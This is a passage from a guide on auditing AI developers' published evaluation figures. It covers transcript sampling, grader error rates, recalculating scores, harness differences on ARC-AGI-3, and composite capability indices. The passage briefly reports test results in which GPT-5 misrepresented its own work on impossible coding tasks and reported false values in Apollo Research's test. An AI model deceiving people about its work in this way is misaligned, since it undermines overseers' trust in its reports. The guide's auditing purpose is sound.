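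If the developer can't supply the excluded transcripts, the auditor can still calculate how much they might matter. Suppose a developer ran 100 attacks, dropped ten and reported 20 successes out of the remaining 90, or 22%. The rate for all 100 would be 20% if the ten dropped attacks had all failed and 30% if they had all succeeded. If a reader would draw the same conclusion from any rate in that range, the missing runs are a minor problem.

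Model cards can also omit whole results. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, an image-based benchmark it would normally include, because many of the images were in the training data and it couldn't write enough equivalent questions to measure the effect. It also left out a Terminal-Bench score for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it couldn't reproduce the model's earlier results. It gave both reasons in the card, so readers know what is missing.

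### How many transcripts to read

Most auditors can't read every transcript, so they check a random sample. Suppose 5% of the grades in a test are wrong. The chance that 59 randomly chosen transcripts contain no wrong grades is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. An auditor who reads 59 and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance of finding no errors would be 5.1%.

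That result is less useful when violations are rare. If a developer reports that 1% of responses broke the rules, a grading error rate of just under 5% could mean that the true figure is several times higher or close to zero. To show that fewer than 1% of grades are wrong, the auditor would need 299 transcripts without an error. If even one of 59 grades is wrong, the auditor can only say that the error rate is below about 7.8%.

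The auditor should fix the sample size in advance and draw the sample from the complete list of runs, including excluded ones. An auditor who keeps reading until the results look good will get too low an estimate. Repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent, so 59 transcripts from six scenarios provide much less evidence than 59 from different scenarios.

An auditor may not have time to read every transcript in full. Mythos Preview used an average of 226,000 tokens per task on BrowseComp, or roughly 170,000 words, so 59 such transcripts would total about ten million words. The auditor can use an AI model to find the passages that decided each grade, as long as a person reads those passages and also reads a few transcripts in full to see what the model missed.

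### Errors by the grader

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 requests, and the model breaks the rules in 1% of its responses. The developer's AI grader catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of good responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good responses | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The reported violation rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged responses don't break any rules. The errors also make improvements look smaller. If a later model broke the rules half as often, its reported rate would fall only to 2.4%.

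This grader is correct 98% of the time, which would look excellent in a system card. But a grader that never flagged anything would be correct 99% of the time, because only 1% of the responses are violations. The auditor should therefore ask for both the share of real violations that the grader catches and the share of good responses that it flags.

With both figures, the auditor can estimate the true rate by subtracting the false-flag rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. In the example, (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) gives 1%. When violations are rare, a small error in the false-flag rate can change this estimate substantially. If the false-flag rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the same reported figure would imply a true rate of about 1.6%.

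Experts can estimate the false-flag rate by regrading a random sample of good responses. Missed violations are harder to measure. In the example, only ten of the 9,712 unflagged responses are violations, so a random sample of 59 would have about a 6% chance of containing even one. A better method is to give the grader responses that experts have already identified as violations, ideally varied ones that include borderline cases.

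One result in the Mythos Preview card shows why the false-flag rate matters. A psychiatrist wrote emotionally charged prompts to test whether the model would respond defensively, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. It flagged 2% of Mythos Preview's answers as defensive, compared with 15% of Claude Opus 4's. The psychiatrist also included 75 control prompts that shouldn't provoke defensiveness, which could be used to check the grader. But even if the grader flagged none of the 75, its false-flag rate could still be as high as 3.9%, so all of the 2% could be mistakes. The drop from 15% is much too large for false flags to explain if the grader's error rates were the same for both models.

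Recent comparisons of AI graders with people or other graders give only limited reassurance that the grades are accurate. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged. Anthropic used three AI judges to grade Mythos Preview's proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and took the lowest score. It acknowledged that two of the judges, which were its own models, might favor Mythos Preview, but the third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no issues with 58 of the 60 proofs. When Anthropic tried the procedure on Opus 4.6, the model scored 42.3%, while MathArena, whose method Anthropic was following, had published a score of 47.0%.

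These comparisons involve code and proofs, where it's usually possible to establish who is right, so they can't substitute for evidence on safety tests. Whether a reply to someone in crisis was appropriate is much more a matter of judgment. The auditor should have at least two specialists grade the same sample without seeing the AI's grades or each other's. If the specialists agree on only 80% of replies, the developer can't reasonably treat a difference of two or three points between models as real without first settling what counts as an appropriate reply.

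## Recalculating the published numbers

A published number can be wrong even when the definitions are good and the data is clean, because someone can copy a figure incorrectly, average the wrong way or fit the wrong statistical model. An auditor can recalculate at three levels. The easiest is to check that the figures in a report agree with each other, which requires no other data but proves only that the report is consistent. Recomputing a metric from the stored grades proves that the published number follows from those grades, but not that the grades are correct. Rerunning the test shows whether another team gets a similar result under the same conditions.

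The first check is quick enough to do for every figure in the claim inventory. Recomputing requires access to records, so it makes sense to start with the figures behind a release decision. Reruns can take weeks, so most audits will include only a few.

### Checking figures against each other

The auditor finds every place a number appears, including charts, captions, the launch post and the slides, and recalculates each difference and percentage from the numbers next to it.

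Statisticians also publish inconsistent numbers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate margins of error for tests of language models, and most later work on the subject starts from it. One of its tables lists scores of 83.6% and 87.7% for two fictional models and gives the difference as 3.1 points, but the difference is 4.1. A later table lists the second model's score as 86.7%, which matches the 3.1-point difference, so the 87.7% is probably a typo.

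An auditor can also check whether a whole number of passes could produce the published percentage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, based on 477 of its 500 tasks. In a single run, 357 passes would give 74.8% and 358 would give 75.1%, so no single run could produce 74.9%. The score is presumably an average over several runs, and an auditor would ask for the result of each run.

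### The GPT-5 launch charts

During its GPT-5 launch livestream on 7 August 2025, OpenAI showed a chart of how often its models deceived users. The data visualization site FlowingData (2025) pointed out the same day that the bar labeled 50.0 was shorter than the bar labeled 47.4. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, the 50% was GPT-5's "coding deception" rate and the 47.4% was that of its predecessor, o3. OpenAI's revised chart put GPT-5 at 16.5%.

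The system card supports the revised figure. OpenAI gave the models coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't get past, such as missing network access, and measured how often they misrepresented what they had done. The card reports a rate of 0.17 for GPT-5's reasoning model and 0.47 for o3. The slide's number for GPT-5 was therefore about three times the rate in the card.

PC Gamer described o3's bar on that slide as roughly three times the height of GPT-5's, which fits 47.4% and 16.5%, so the error was in the label. A chart of coding scores earlier in the livestream had correct labels, but its bar for 69.1% was the same height as the one for 30.8%. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged both kinds of mistake and blamed tired people working late.

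The wrong label made GPT-5 look slightly more deceptive than o3, contrary to Tech.co's claim that the charts made GPT-5 look better at avoiding deception than it was. Auditors should record whether each error favors the developer's product, because a developer has little reason to invent an error that makes its product look worse.

Anyone who compared the slide with the launch post could have caught the mistake. In the post, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was "less deceptive than o3 across the board", which can't be true if GPT-5's rate is 50% and o3's is 47.4%. Even with the right figure, the phrase is a little strong, because the card's breakdown of the coding test shows GPT-5 doing better on 10 of the 11 types of obstacle.

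OpenAI corrected the charts on its website, but the original video was still on YouTube when PC Gamer wrote its article. An auditor who asks for a correction should list every place where the wrong figure appears. The card and the revised chart agree, but both could come from the same faulty calculation, and an auditor could rule that out only by checking the stored grades.

### Recomputing from the stored grades

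The auditor needs a file with one row per attempt, giving the prompt, the attempt number, the model snapshot, the grade and whether the developer excluded the attempt. The auditor should write new code from the metric's definition before looking at the developer's script, since rerunning the script would only repeat any mistakes in it. The calculation involves no randomness, so the result should match the published figure to the last digit.

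When a recalculated rate doesn't match the published one, the two may have been averaged differently. Suppose a model breaks the rules on 1% of 900 easy prompts and 20% of 100 hard ones. Pooling all the prompts gives a violation rate of 2.9%, while averaging the two groups' rates gives 10.5%.

The margins of error need recomputing as well. For a rate *p* over *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used this formula even for tests that gave partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide. The intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow, because many questions share a passage and the formula treats them as independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates suitable intervals from stored results for each test item.

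A correctly calculated confidence interval can also cover less uncertainty than readers expect. For the tests of dangerous capabilities in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and always fails the other 50. Resampling its attempts gives 50% every time, so the interval has no width. If the 100 problems are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar ones, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. OpenAI warns in the card that its method can underestimate the uncertainty. The narrow interval is fine for a claim about those exact problems, but safety claims are nearly always about a wider class.

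### Running the test again

To rerun a test, the auditor needs the same model snapshot, test items, system prompt, harness and tools. The auditor must also match the sampling temperature (how randomly the model chooses words), the amount of reasoning allowed, time and length limits, number of attempts, safeguards, and the grader and its instructions.

One sentence in a prompt can affect a test result more than the choice of model. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test in which GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when Apollo Research added a strong nudge towards the model's goal. The rates for o3 were 0% without the nudge and 1% with it.

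Outsiders cannot use some of the settings that developers test with. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on GPT-5 at a higher verbosity than customers could select. Models also change after release. In the card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch.

The score will vary between runs even with identical settings. If a model broke the rules on 14 of 1,000 prompts and the violations fall at random across the prompts, a second run could easily produce anything from 4 to 24. If the same 14 prompts cause violations every time, the second run will also produce 14. Most tests fall somewhere in between. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three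 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it had an even chance of succeeding at each inconsistent task, its scores on two single runs of 100 such tasks would usually be within about eight points of each other. Averaging six runs per task, as METR does, would reduce that difference to about three points.

Chance could also explain the two-point gap between the leaderboard maintainer's and Anthropic's runs of GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, so the gap doesn't prove that either team made a mistake. Before rerunning a benchmark, an auditor should decide how large a gap would count as a failure to reproduce the result.

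Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop answers from varying, because this changes the behavior under test. In one of the paper's examples, a model that averages 67% at the normal temperature scores 75% at zero. Asking each question several times is a better remedy, but it has a limited benefit. If difficulty is spread evenly across a test's questions, asking each one four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions.

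The auditor can also test the procedure itself by comparing two sets of answers from the same model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a "null test". If the analysis finds a clear difference between the two sets, something is wrong with the analysis.

### Fourteen violations against twenty-two

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is safer than its predecessor. The new model broke the rules on 14 of 1,000 harmful prompts and the old one on 22, so the rates are 1.4% and 2.2%. The standard error of the difference is

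√(0.014 × 0.986/1,000 + 0.022 × 0.978/1,000) ≈ 0.0059, or 0.59 percentage points.

The difference is 0.8 points, with a 95% interval of about −0.4 to 2.0. The new model could be two points better or slightly worse, so this test doesn't establish that it is safer. The developer can truthfully write that the new model broke the rules less often in this test. If the true rates were 1.4% and 2.2%, the developer would need about 4,300 prompts per model for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

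A paired comparison needs fewer prompts if both models answered the same ones. The calculation above assumes the two models' results are independent, but some prompts are hard for any model. A paired comparison counts only the prompts on which the models differed. If, out of *n* prompts, the new model alone committed a violation on *b* and the old model alone on *c*, the standard error is √((*b* + *c*)/*n* − *d*²)/√*n*, where *d* is the difference in violation rates. The models' violation totals are 14 and 22 in every row below.

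| Both models broke the rules | Only the new model | Only the old model | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 prompts | 14 | 22 | −0.4 to 2.0 points |
| 6 prompts | 8 | 16 | −0.2 to 1.8 points |
| 12 prompts | 2 | 10 | 0.1 to 1.5 points |

In the last row the interval excludes zero, so the same totals now support the developer's claim. Because there are so few violations, the auditor should check the result with an exact test. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as lopsided as ten to two would occur about 4% of the time, so the claim narrowly passes.

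Readers can't calculate the paired interval from two percentages, so the developer has to publish either the interval or the grades for each prompt. When a developer takes a rival's score from the rival's own report, it usually doesn't have the rival's grades for each prompt and has to use the wider, unpaired interval.

### Prompts built from templates

Both calculations assume that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. But developers often build test sets from templates, for example by asking for the same dangerous instructions on behalf of a student, a novelist and a nurse. A model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others.

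Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 100 templates with ten versions each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.3. The variance of the average is then larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the test gives only as much information as about 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270 independent prompts. This formula follows from Miller's more general one when all the groups are the same size.

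Every margin becomes about 1.9 times as wide. The first interval for the two models now runs from −1.4 to 3.0 points. If the differences between the models cluster just as strongly, the best paired interval runs from −0.5 to 2.1 points, and the claim fails again because that range includes zero.

The size of the effect varies widely in real tests. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On another reading benchmark, the correct standard error was only 10% larger than the naive one.

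Comparisons made by the same person can also form a cluster, because each person has their own idea of what counts as safer. In the GPT-5 card, 25 specialists compared answers from GPT-5 and o3 about planning violent attacks, and judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time, with an interval of 63.7% to 66.5%. An interval that narrow would normally take about 4,450 independent comparisons, or nearly 180 per person. The real uncertainty is probably larger, unless OpenAI's adjustments for conversation and user already account for differences between the specialists. The result is far enough above 50% that GPT-5 would probably still be rated safer than o3.

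Many published comparisons have no margin of error to check. The deception table in the GPT-5 card has none, nor do the virology results in two of the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored. The margins that developers do give may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. An auditor would have to multiply such standard errors by 1.7 to 2.5 to correct them.

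### METR's correction of March 2026

An auditor can reproduce a number to the last digit and still miss a mistake in the statistical model behind it. METR's time horizons had one until March 2026. METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time *t* as

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The method is supposed to pick the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR (2026) explained that its code had also subtracted a penalty for large values of *β*, a technique called regularization. This penalty favored shallow curves over steep ones, regardless of the data.

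For the strongest models, most of the test tasks are shorter than the time horizon, so the curve has to extend beyond most of the data. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. The curve through that point falls to 50% at 8 hours if *β* is 1, and at about 9.3 hours if *β* is 0.9. The penalty therefore inflated the horizons of strong models, and removing it lowered those of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models, so the mistake also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

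METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, but an auditor who ran that code would have got the same inflated figures. Rerunning all the tasks wouldn't have helped either. An auditor could have exposed the problem by writing their own fitting code from the published description, or by simulating data from a model with a known time horizon and checking whether METR's code recovered it.

The correction was small compared with the uncertainty METR already reported, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Those intervals cover the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts, but not the error from fitting a curve of the wrong shape. METR tested the effect of the curve's shape by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its time horizon fell from 12 hours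 to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve and moving its 50% point towards longer tasks.

Other reasonable choices matter as much. Leaving out the public tasks cut the same model's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it did unusually well on a few of them. The task lengths are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. An auditor should ask for the results under several such choices and report the range next to the headline figure.

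METR disclosed the mistake in stages. On 3 March it changed the results and added a line to its update log about "a regularization mistake that affected our measurements", without giving the size or direction of the change. On 20 March it published the formulas, a comparison of old and new values for every model, and the tests of other choices. Anyone who copied a time horizon from METR's January table still has the old value, so an auditor who finds a METR time horizon in a system card should check when the developer copied it.

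## Reconciling developers' figures with public dashboards

A published figure can match every recalculation and still differ from another published figure for the same model on the same test. To reconcile the two, the auditor compares the conditions under which each was produced and works out how much of the gap each difference in conditions explains. Any remaining gap may be due to chance, an error, or an undisclosed difference.

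### Eight conditions to compare

The auditor compares the developer's figure with the dashboard's and checks eight conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for its flagship model, has an example of each.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The GPT-5.6 Sol in the tables differs slightly from the one in ChatGPT's chat mode |
| Safeguards | Astra took two hacking tests without the safeguards that customers get |
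| Task set | The OSWorld 2.0 scores cover only tasks that work without internet access |
| Harness | On one benchmark, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness |
| Effort or budget | Each score is the best at any level of reasoning effort |
| Scoring rule | Agents get partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Index version | The scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are for version 4.1.1 |
| Date | OpenAI changed several scores within hours of publication |

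Many of these differences in test conditions appear only in footnotes, so the auditor should read those first. The most useful evidence is a third figure produced under the same conditions as either the developer's or the dashboard's, except for one, because it isolates that condition's effect. If no such figure exists, the auditor can ask for another run or calculate the largest effect the difference could have had. If part of the gap is too large to be chance and has no known cause, the auditor should report it as unexplained rather than guess.

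### Two scores for Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model, private task set, scoring rule and date were the same for both scores, and ARC Prize mentions no difference in safeguards, so the remaining possible explanations for the gap are the harness and the reasoning effort.

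The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it summarizes long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
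| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, which differ in both harness and reasoning effort. At maximum effort, switching from the standard harness to the adapter raised the score by 35.9 points, and then lowering the effort to high added 1.3. In the other order, lowering the effort reduced the score by 7.9 points, and switching harness added 45.1. Either way, the harness accounts for nearly all of the 37.2-point gap. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

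An auditor would still want to ask ARC Prize why Astra did worse in the standard harness at low effort than at no effort, and where a reported score of 66% came from. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, gave that figure in a post as the standard-harness score, but no row in the table has that value.

The table probably explains another discrepancy. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%. That matches the adapter at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the same harness at high effort. OpenAI may simply have replaced the maximum-effort score with the best score at any effort, which is the rule stated in its post.

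Readers also need the scoring rule to compare Astra with people. ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true because the first figure is the share of environments that people can solve, while the second is an average score that depends on how few actions each tester needed. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but that result comes from the adapter at maximum effort and doesn't apply to either of the two headline runs.

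### Which harness to use

OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but it doesn't give Astra's standard score or mention that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

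OpenAI had explained its objection to the official harness five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move in a game, so the model had to work out the rules again. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model needed about a sixth as many output tokens.

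OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use its products. ARC Prize wants to test every developer's model through the same minimal interface, and now publishes both results with labels. A customer building on OpenAI's software will learn more from the adapter score, while someone comparing developers should use the standard one. An auditor shouldn't accept a table that mixes the two without labeling each score. Using the 38.3% in OpenAI's table wouldn't make the comparison valid, because that score comes from the public games and Astra's 99.9% comes from the private ones.

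### Scores that change after publication

Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra post and found that five metrics had changed within about three hours of the first version. Some then changed again. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. These scores fit a set of 41 problems, with 36, 32 and 34 solved, so the ten-point drop would be a difference of four problems. Forlini notes that developers usually take rivals' scores from public leaderboards. When they do, the auditor can check which score the leaderboard showed on the date the developer took it.

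Not every change favored OpenAI, which raised Sol's score on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, making Astra's 39% look less impressive. OpenAI told Forlini that it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't use. A copy of the post with other revised scores lists 5.5% again, so OpenAI apparently reversed it. The rule "maximum at any effort" is therefore incomplete unless the developer adds that customers must be able to select that effort.

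OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model and the test settings are still changing in the days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score. Until they do, an auditor should save a dated copy of the document on the first day and cite that copy in every finding.

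### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When Epoch tested the released model in April 2025, it measured about 10%, and no single run isolates the cause of the difference.

OpenAI's and Epoch's tests differed in at least four ways. OpenAI tested a pre-release version, gave it a lot of computing power, and used its own harness. The problem sets also differed. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's test had 290.

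By a rough calculation, the new problems account for at most about ten of the 15 points. A quarter of 180 is 45 problems. If the larger set contained all of the smaller one, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new problems would score 15.5%. The rest of the gap must come from the model version, the computing power or the harness, since chance is an unlikely explanation when the standard error on Epoch's 10% is less than two points.

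Neither organization needed to have made a mistake. But a customer who bought access to o3 in April 2025 on the strength of the December figure would have expected more than twice the performance that Epoch measured. (Both tests also used the old problem set, in which Epoch later found many errors.)

### How Epoch's index works

Developers also compare their models using composite indices, which are harder to reconcile because each score depends on many others. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

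The method gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The formula for the expected score, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises for stronger models. In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

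Epoch estimates all of these values together from the published scores, which works only if different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. Suppose two groups of models had taken entirely separate sets of benchmarks. Adding ten points to the values for every model and benchmark in the second group wouldn't change any expected score, so the data couldn't show which group's models were stronger. A few models that had taken benchmarks from both sets would make the groups comparable, but an error in those few results would shift all the other estimates.

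The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. Because Epoch fits all the models together, a model's ECI can change when Epoch adds data about other models, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. A model's ECI can therefore differ between months even if nobody has retested it.

The method is least precise for a model whose ability is above the difficulty of most of the benchmarks. On a test with a slope of 0.21, a model 20 points above the test's difficulty should score 98.5%, and one 25 points above should score 99.5%. One faulty question in a hundred could hide that difference. For a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty, the same five points would raise the score from 50% to 74%.

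### Anthropic's version of the index

In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an adapted version of this index to judge whether its models were improving faster than before. The method came from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI. Anthropic's data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Only a few tests and models connected the internal scores to the public ones, so Anthropic warned that its values weren't comparable with public ECI scores. A day after publishing the card, it renamed its version "Anthropic ECI", or AECI, to prevent confusion, though the section heading still says "ECI".

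Anthropic plotted the AECI of each model that had advanced the company's frontier, fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean progress was twice as fast. The result was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model marked the break. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the card, the ratio was 4.28 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6, 1.86 at Opus 4.5 and about 2 at Sonnet 4.5.

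A simplified example shows how much the choice of breakpoint can affect the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. Suppose an index had been rising by one point a month, and the newest model gained eight points in two months. With the break at the previous model, the later slope is four points a month and the ratio is 4. With the break four months earlier, the index gains 12 points over the later six months, and the ratio is 2. Both calculations use the same data, but the first depends almost entirely on one new model.

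The weak connection to public scores affects the ratio less than the values themselves. An error that shifted all of Anthropic's models up or down by the same amount, or stretched the whole scale, would leave the ratio unchanged. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem, because a set that happened to suit Mythos Preview would raise only the last point on the chart. Anthropic called benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. It also reported that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made that model's score especially uncertain.

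The card is inconsistent about how stable the ratio is. Anthropic wrote in the validation section that removing groups of benchmarks and models had confirmed the ratio's "relative stability", but wrote in the conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly across dataset and methodological changes". An auditor should ask for the ratio from each of those checks.

The error bars on the chart may also be too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and plotted the range that contained 95% of the results. Any two of those subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results tend to agree. For a simple average, this procedure gives intervals about half as wide as they should be if the benchmarks are a sample from a larger pool. AECI isn't a simple average, but an auditor with the data could check how much its intervals widen when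 each refit uses a full-sized sample drawn with replacement.

Outsiders can check some of this. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to the public code for ECI, so anyone can run the method on public scores and see whether the results show a similar bend. They can also estimate the AECI values from Anthropic's chart and refit the lines. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values extracted this way because Anthropic had published only a plot. Anthropic could have published a table of the same values with little effort and without revealing anything new.

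Outsiders can't check the scores on the internal benchmarks, whether those benchmarks measure what Anthropic thinks they do, or what the ratio would be with a different selection of benchmarks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 also has an AECI section, so an auditor of later cards should check whether the set of internal benchmarks has changed. If it has, the new chart isn't a continuation of the old one, even if both have the same name.

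### What a large comparison of sources found

*Evaluation Cards* appeared in June 2026 as an attempt to do part of this reconciliation automatically. The project collects results from leaderboards, test software and community contributions, and gives matching names to the models and benchmarks. It then places each score on a path with five levels:

1. the family, a group of related benchmarks;
2. the composite, an index that combines several benchmarks (if the score is part of one);
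3. the benchmark itself;
4. the split, such as the algebra questions within a mathematics test;
5. the metric, meaning the scoring rule.

GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" has a full path of five levels: the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis composite, the MATH-500 benchmark, the advanced-math split and the accuracy metric. An auditor can compare scores at these same levels to check whether two with the same label measure the same thing.

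The project attaches four signals to the results.

| Signal | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Are the basic settings for a rerun available? | It ignores random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How much of a 28-field form is filled in? | It measures whether information is present, not whether the test was good |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what known risks does the benchmark carry? | Evaluators describe their own relationship to the developer |
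| Comparability | Do scores from different setups or organizations agree? | One threshold applies to every test |

The collection in *Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations (101,843 results in the abstract, 101,955 in the main text). Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lack a basic setting. The maximum answer length is missing from 95.6% of them and the sampling temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, two further fields, on the plan and the limits of the test, are always empty. For the typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the form is filled in.

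For 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party reported a score, so most published scores have no other score to be reconciled with. In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold.

The project also gives a much lower disagreement rate, 7.2%, across all of the roughly 900 pairs with several reporters. For many of these pairs, the reporters probably used different metrics or splits, leaving no two scores to compare. The 51.9% rate is therefore the better measure of how often comparable scores disagree. However, it covers only 181 groups that happened to attract several testers, so it is not evidence that half of all published scores are unreliable.

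### Limits of the comparison

The project applies the same 5% threshold to every test, however many questions the test has. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Two honestly reported runs would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time, and the project would flag many of those differences. On a test with 10,000 questions, a three-point gap would be far too large to attribute to chance, but the project wouldn't flag it.

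A fixed threshold works especially badly for rare violations. If the threshold is five percentage points, as the project's examples suggest, a developer could report a violation rate of 0.5% and an outside tester 4% without triggering a warning, even though the second rate is eight times the first. An auditor should compare the gap with its margin of error and, for low rates, also check the ratio.

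Settings missing from the collection may still be public, for example in a developer's system card that the project's software didn't read. For 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6%. The 0.0% rate probably reflects how the project gathered developers' scores more than what every developer disclosed. The project describes these gaps as properties of the public record, but an auditor should check the original documents for a sample of entries before repeating that claim.

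### Faults on the dashboard side

When a developer's figure and a dashboard disagree, the dashboard may be the one at fault.

One fault is selective submission. LMArena is a site that ranks models using people's votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together had received less than a third.

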